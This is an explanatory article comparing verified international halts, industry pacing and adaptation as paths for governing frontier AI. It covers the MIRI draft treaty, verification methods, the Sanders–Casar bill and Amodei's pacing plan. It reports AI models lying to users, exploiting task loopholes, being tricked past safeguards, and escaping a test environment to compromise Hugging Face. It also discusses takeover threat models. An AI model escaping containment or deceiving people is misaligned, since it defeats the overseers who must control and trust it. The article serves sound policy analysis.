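# Long-run outcomes of frontier AI governance: coordinated restraint or adaptation after capabilities spread

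## The two outcomes and what it means for one to last

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and company practices that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Analysts describe two long-run outcomes it could settle into. Under coordinated restraint, several companies or states jointly accept limits on frontier development, check that the others comply (known as verification), and keep to the limits for years or decades. Under adaptation, dangerous capabilities spread from their first developers to many other people and organisations, and societies change so that those capabilities do less harm.

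Restraint can be stricter or looser. A halt forbids anyone to build systems above a set level until agreed conditions are met, while pacing slows frontier progress so that safety work can keep up. Adaptation also varies, since a society may do much or little to delay the spread of capabilities, called diffusion, before it has to live with the result.

### How developers make AI systems, and why copies are cheap

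Today's leading systems use neural networks, which are large webs of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The main expense is computing power, or compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

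Inference is the use of a trained model, whose weights are already fixed, to answer a user's question. It costs much less than training. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) contrasts training costs in the millions of dollars with as little as a few cents per use. Newer systems that reason through intermediate steps need more compute for each answer, so serving millions of users still takes a lot of hardware, but serving a single user takes far less than a training cluster.

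Copying a trained model is cheap because the model is a file of numbers, called weights. The developer paid for the search that found those numbers, and whoever holds the file can skip the search. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests, which lets the developers monitor use and withdraw the service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users can strip out its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open one. Developers can also copy abilities more slowly through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, as Bengio and colleagues note, but it can spread abilities even from models whose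 weights stay on the developer's computers.

Because few actors can train a leading model and a great many can run one, Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that rules are easier to enforce at the training stage. This is why many proposals centre on a training compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train one model.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the start of the year, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could finish some tasks of about half an hour. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI. More than a billion people use AI, and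 it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring the models remain imperfect. No international agreement caps frontier development, though some leaders of these companies have called for a slower pace this year.

### An ordinary year under each outcome

In an imagined tenth year of coordinated restraint, large data-centre operators report in January how many advanced chips they hold and how big their largest training runs were. An international inspectorate checks the reports against a ledger that tracks each chip from the factory onwards, a scheme that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss. A laboratory that wants to train above the threshold must apply for permission, which it may get under pacing once its safety tests satisfy the inspectors, but not under a halt. In the summer a technical committee lowers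 the threshold because better methods now achieve the same ability with fewer calculations. One government accuses another of hiding a data centre, but inspectors find that the cluster there forecasts the weather, and the dispute drops out of the news. Most people keep using the AI that the agreement permits and seldom think about the agreement.

In a hypothetical tenth year of adaptation, a leading company announces that its newest model can break into control software that many water utilities use. Everyone in the field expects freely downloadable models to be able to do the same before long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this buffer, software firms use the new model to find flaws in their own products, utilities install the repairs, and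 the government rehearses recovery from a large attack. Other precautions on Toner's list are already routine, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for disease outbreaks. In the autumn, an open-weight model with the same ability appears, and somebody uses it in an attack that cuts off one region's water supply for two days. The speed of the recovery is a measure of resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adjust.

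### Three tests of a lasting outcome

Here, an outcome is stable if the main actors have reason to keep it and it survives shocks and technical change. This definition combines several properties that are useful to consider separately.

An outcome can last in three senses. The first is *incentives*, meaning that no major actor gains by leaving. The second is *robustness*, meaning that the arrangement survives accidents, changes of government and new technology. The third is *irreversibility*, meaning how hard it would be for an actor to leave even if it wanted to.

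An arrangement can satisfy one of these and fail another. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the parties gave up little, because the defences of the day would not have changed the strategic balance. The treaty suited both parties' incentives for decades, but it depended on the state of the technology, and the United States withdrew when missile defence began to look workable.

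The tests apply differently to the two outcomes. Any party with chips and engineers could in principle leave coordinated restraint by resuming forbidden development. Leaving the other outcome would mean taking capabilities back from the people who already have them, which may be impossible once weights are published. Even if the spread of capabilities can't be reversed, adaptation can lapse, since a government may let its stockpiles expire or stop paying for disease monitoring while the dangerous capability remains.

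An outcome is not better just because it is irreversible. The research group Convergence Analysis, which writes about possible "endgames" for AI governance, wants an endgame to keep humanity safe and keep its options open, and a bad arrangement that nobody can leave does not keep those options open. The group also wants an endgame to last much longer than the years or decades at issue here, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years.

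### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction Toner draws between two aims a policy can have. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at the time, while a fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it.

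The two aims diverge as training gets cheaper. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous ability first costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. The ability would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $46,000 after seven. A rule that the developers of the world's ten largest training runs must admit inspectors would still cover only ten runs. A rule that nobody may have the dangerous ability would at first restrict a few giant companies, but after seven years it would have to restrict anyone who could raise $46,000.

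Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first the authorities would only have to watch enrichment plants and large stocks of ore. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective over time.

She limits her argument to misuse, for example by terrorists. She is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. She also reports that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, say they worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse and want a delay of a year or two, so some of the disagreement is between people with different aims. Loss of control may not be a danger only at the frontier. If systems above a certain level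 of capability are dangerous whoever builds them, the danger will spread as that level becomes cheaper to reach, unless someone finds a reliable way to make such systems safe in the meantime.

A halt starts as a limit on the frontier and becomes a limit on a fixed level of ability. At first, only the handful of developers at the frontier could break it. But the ceiling stays where it is while chips and methods improve, so after some years the parties are policing a level of ability that more developers can reach. How soon that happens depends on how much the halt also slows the research that makes training cheaper. Pacing lets the ceiling rise, so it stays closer to a limit on the frontier, though each ability it allows starts to become cheaper at once. Adaptation accepts the falling cost, but it needs the frontier to move slowly enough to leave a usable buffer for preparing before new abilities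 spread. Toner grants that the prospects would be poor if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil.

### The nuclear origin of the question

In June 1945, before any atomic bomb had been dropped on a city, scientists on the American bomb project presented a very similar choice to the Secretary of War in the *Franck Report* (1945). They did not expect secrecy or a monopoly on uranium ore to prevent an arms race. They hoped for an international agreement backed by real controls, perhaps rationing ore or accounting for every pound mined. Without one, the only protection they could see was to disperse the country's industry and city populations. They estimated that ten tons of atomic explosives could devastate 500 square miles or more, so the United States would have to disperse until no area of that size was worth attacking. Other nations might need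 three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to catch up fully, and the country might have only that long to disperse, which made the period in effect an adaptation buffer.

The following spring, a board of consultants to the State Department proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on dangerous atomic activities. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that inspection alone could not secure a ban while nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need some 300 inspectors, and an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science. Their criteria for a workable plan come close to the test of robustness: warning signs early enough for others to act, relative security for each nation if the whole plan collapsed, and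 the flexibility to cope with new dangers. They drew confidence from knowing that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and observed that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had worked as well. On Toner's account, the means to build a fixed AI capability become a little easier to obtain every year.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union countered with its own plan within days, and by the end of the year the talks had failed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge that the failure was overdetermined, given that mistrust and conflicting interests were already well advanced. Bertrand Russell had suggested that the United States use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on countries outside its alliance, by war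 if necessary.

The strategist Bernard Brodie planned for a world in which several states had the bomb. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he argued that governments should make retaliation as certain as they could, so that no aggressor would expect an easy victory. He also warned that a state might break any ban merely out of fear that others were breaking it. Deterrence also has a weakness, since Convergence Analysis objects that it protects only to the extent that the nuclear powers behave rationally.

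The settlement that states eventually reached mixes these ideas, with restraint for most countries and deterrence among a few. Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), commits each nuclear-weapon state not to transfer such weapons to anyone. States without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and accept inspections in return for help with civil nuclear power.

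This precedent has limits when applied to AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe list several. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is already used throughout the economy, and outsiders can verify nuclear activities more easily than AI activities. They add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can retaliate after a first strike, whereas no such plateau is in sight for AI. That difference matters for the incentives test because a limit is easier to accept when exceeding it would bring little benefit.

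In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) argued that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless humanity greatly strengthens both preventive policing and global governance.

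## The case for a verified international halt

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns dangerous technologies in general. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a similar argument about artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They want governments to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) turns this aim into a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

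### Why its advocates want to stop

Scher and colleagues mainly fear loss of control. Nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its weights or edit the weights to insert a chosen goal. They argue that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. It might do so deliberately, to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal for which human survival didn't matter. They also worry about war, terrorism and mass unemployment, but think humanity would probably survive those.

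They point to smaller failures as evidence. Users can trick leading models into giving answers that the developers tried to block, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in a task. More serious failures have happened since they wrote. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These cases show that developers cannot reliably control the systems they already have. The cases are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because escaping from a test is a long way from overpowering humanity.

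Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues need only a weaker claim, that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Such figures are opinions, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Even so, a sceptic would have to put the chance very low to reject the argument, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power already guard against far less likely and less deadly risks. It is easier to object that a halt would not work, and much of the treaty is meant to address that objection.

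Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so developers discover a dangerous ability after they have created it. Scher and colleagues therefore want a limit with a wide safety margin, though it could be looser if governments knew how far training could go before it became dangerous. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but use the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute.

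A government that stopped too late would have a much harder job. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save its weights at intervals. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone, so a government could delete a dangerous model in good faith and still fail to convince a rival that it had. The same problem arises with a model that is dangerous because people could misuse it, so it should matter even to readers who doubt that an AI system would turn on its makers.

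A model that can do AI research raises the same problem. Its owner could use it to find better training methods without another large training run, and a limit on training would not prevent that. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before such a model exists. In 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgment is harder to maintain in December 2026, when AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A limit on training achieves less by itself as existing models become able to do more of this work.

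Scher and colleagues reject two less demanding alternatives to a long halt. They argue against relying on adaptation because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers may have their tools before defenders finish the repairs. They also argue against a short pause during which AI systems work out how to make their successors safe, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and leaders could always end a long halt early.

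The halt would also have to cover every country. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### The limits on training

The draft puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

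The thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the individual calculations that chips perform during training.

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
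| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

To get approval in the middle band, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and provide copies of the model on request. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow exceptions to the ceiling, such as for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety tests.

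The proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the existing frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by the middle of that year. Their owners could keep running them, but a separate limit on further training would prevent large improvements. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low to leave room for better methods, and they compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. They call their numbers best guesses.

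### Chips and research

A limit on calculations works only as well as the control over the chips that perform them. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit.

The limit of sixteen H100s follows from the training thresholds. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and roughly twice as many at 8-bit. Sixteen of them, running at 8-bit precision and half capacity, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a person with a permitted cluster could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but reaching the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, which is impractical.

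The cluster limit would do little to stop people from running powerful models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open models. This is tolerable only while no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, and Barnett thinks a dangerous one would very likely fit on a permitted cluster too.

Owners would keep their chips. Those with large data centres could leave them in place and admit monitors, while those with small clusters would move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. Each state would register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. States could destroy broken chips only under supervision, since someone might otherwise repair them in secret.

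Under the search schedule in an appendix, authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. This conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16. The longer period seems more realistic, because a 16-chip cluster is hard to tell apart from ordinary office equipment.

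New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Chips have the same role in this plan that uranium had in the American proposal of 1946. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods that a group of supplier states controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Under the draft agreement, monitors would track each chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would refuse to sell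 chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging chip industry makes the task harder.

The draft's most unusual provisions restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Scher and colleagues think these limits are necessary because the computation needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, which would gradually make any fixed threshold useless. Researchers would remain free to apply AI to fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about restricting research and acknowledge that much of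 the relevant knowledge is already widespread in private companies.

### Violations, withdrawal and a gradual start

A state that suspected another of cheating could demand that it explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

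A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. It is doubtful that these terms would deter a determined government. North Korea, an example given in the commentary itself, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

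Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical route to the treaty in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Next they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test the verification methods before the treaty took effect. Once it was in force, researchers would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the world would build it only after they were solved. This sequence is politically easier than an immediate halt, but it gives up some of the safety margin that the plan is meant to protect, because companies could keep training larger models until the treaty took effect.

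### How inspectors would check compliance

Verification starts with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where they are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also report its own location by exchanging messages with servers in known places, since a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

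Counting chips does not reveal how they are being used, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a question produces only a small amount of text. Inspectors could exploit this difference by restricting the chips' connections. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips keep fast links to one another but share a very slow link to everything else. The group can still answer users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join a larger training run.

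Data centres could also log their work. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results matched, then check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few to hide a forbidden run. The rerun could expose commercial or military secrets unless it took place on computers that both governments trusted. If no method gave enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

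Finding undeclared sites requires different methods. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Sites of that size usually have substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

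Illegal research may not need an unusual building, so the authorities would have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, which suggests that the work is at an early stage.

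The simplest verification methods already work in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Chip monitoring would make inspections less intrusive, but Barnett reports that it has not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations to a system that could withstand an attack by a state.

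| Method | What it would show | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay in place | Routine at nuclear sites; possible at data centres once governments grant access |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Available now, but weak against small clusters |
| Sales records | Who bought which chips | Available now, but smuggled chips are missing |
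| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden chips and forbidden research | Familiar from other fields; whistleblowers need new legal protection |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Chips cannot join a large training run | Likely to need only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Rerunning logged jobs | Declared work matches actual work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Location and usage reports from the chip | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Prototypes |
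| Proof that a model is gone | No copies remain | Unsolved |

A halt that began now would depend on foreign inspectors with continuous access to data centres. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Much of the difficulty would then be political rather than technical, because governments would have to accept such intrusive inspections.

### Whether a secret project could escape

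A government could sign the agreement and continue AI development in secret, but Scher and colleagues argue that a project large enough to matter would leave many traces. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and intelligence services can probably locate those with around 10,000. Even a classified programme is likely to have bought its chips through suppliers that keep records. It would also need skilled researchers, whose absence from their usual jobs might attract attention, and any of its staff might report it. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, and they want an agreement before governments build them.

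They are themselves unsure whether authorities could find a site with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On the assumptions behind the 16-chip limit, 1,000 H100s would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about 12 days. But that ceiling is far below the frontier. The same chips would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale that governments treated as the frontier in 2024. A site with 10,000 chips could finish that run in four months, but intelligence services would have a fair chance of finding a site that large. The reply is therefore fairly convincing about a secret attempt to match the frontier with today's methods. It is much less convincing about a small team that finds a far more efficient method, so it depends heavily on the research limits, which are the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

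Smuggling makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably entered China illegally. If the authorities failed to trace even 1% of them, 1,000 to 10,000 chips would be missing. Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, but tracking works less well for chips with no sales records. Baker and colleagues concede that underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites would be hard to find with their methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal underwater sites, which nobody had seriously studied before. It also notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build such sites at the scale needed for frontier training.

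The draft's rules for surprise inspections also have a weakness. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have their intelligence services, and a refusal would be a warning sign. The draft also permits lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a project. These concessions may be necessary to get the two countries to sign, but they leave the checks weakest in the countries best able to cheat.

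Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the measures would work. They add that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### What the halt requires politically

Leaders in both Washington and Beijing would have to believe that superintelligence threatened their own countries, whoever built it. The United States would give up its technological lead, both countries would admit foreign inspectors, and AI companies and their investors would bear large losses. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling it on nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries might join in return for supervised access to chips, or under the threat of sanctions.

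Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. It is less clear that rivals would accept such checks on a technology from which both expect large economic gains.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. US President Donald Trump has since moved further from their position. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). He seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of systems that exceed human abilities. But he also said he would not rein the technology in.

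### The Sanders and Casar bill

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would impose a version of the halt in the United States. They had announced it on 3 September, when Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

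The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, after which developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Existing federal policy is much less strict. In June Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's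 *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026).

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders's bill changed during September. In an early summary from his Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors might have argued that some existing systems already met that definition. The version unveiled on 23 September covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

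Both versions define the forbidden system by its abilities, whereas the MIRI treaty limits the computation used to train it. The bill's approach more directly targets what its supporters fear, but a developer might not know that it had built an illegal system until after training. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Barnett's point about copies applies here, since officials could watch a company delete a model and still not know whether another copy existed.

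The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. Without an agreement, the United States would be stopping alone, and Scher and colleagues expect that to gain only about six months. The pause might not last that long, because it would end once the department had its rules and review process in place. American companies could then resume work on advanced AI under federal supervision, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

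## The case for slowing the frontier without stopping it

Some leaders of the companies that the Sanders and Casar bill would restrict also want to slow frontier development, but they oppose stopping it. During 2026 they first asked for the means to slow down, then proposed limits on themselves and their rivals. They worry most that AI now does much of the work of building better AI, so capabilities could improve faster than anyone learns to control them.

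### How leading developers came to support pacing

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published evidence for this worry in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

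Claude was less good at choosing a research direction. Favaro and Clark looked at 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a separate copy of Claude rated the newest model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the figure was about 20%. People therefore still had an important part in choosing what to do next. If AI took over that choice too, systems could design and train their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

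Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, after settling what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. If one company paused alone, the main effect would be to change which company was in the lead.

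*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because the statement requests tools for slowing down rather than a slowdown, people could sign it without agreeing on when to use them.

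In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones, whereas today's models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something useful to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he offers no calculation to support this judgment.

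Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman's support was the most concrete because outsiders could check whether he kept his promise.

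### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have ongoing access to each company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. An evaluator with this access might notice a much better training method, which an inspector who only counted chips would miss.

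Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thinks the companies have not provided everything that "employee-like" access suggests, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

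In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to start voluntarily while legislators work on binding rules, because laws take time.

The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises Amodei's four levels of ambition for such an agreement. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, under which a government would give up little unless it wanted such weapons. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is near the top, and the highest level is a full pause. Amodei called agreement on a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model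 development*.

Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites can count missiles. This is a serious problem because AI agents doing research mostly run existing models, so much of their work would look like ordinary use to an inspector. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but each government would have to admit evaluators that the other trusted.

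Amodei would meanwhile restrict China's access to advanced chips and try to prevent theft and distillation of American models. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they can slow down without falling behind. This approach makes the third step harder to negotiate, and the early response was discouraging. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

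### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined American legislation based on the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table combines his five principles with details from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also includes what Anthropic already does or has promised.

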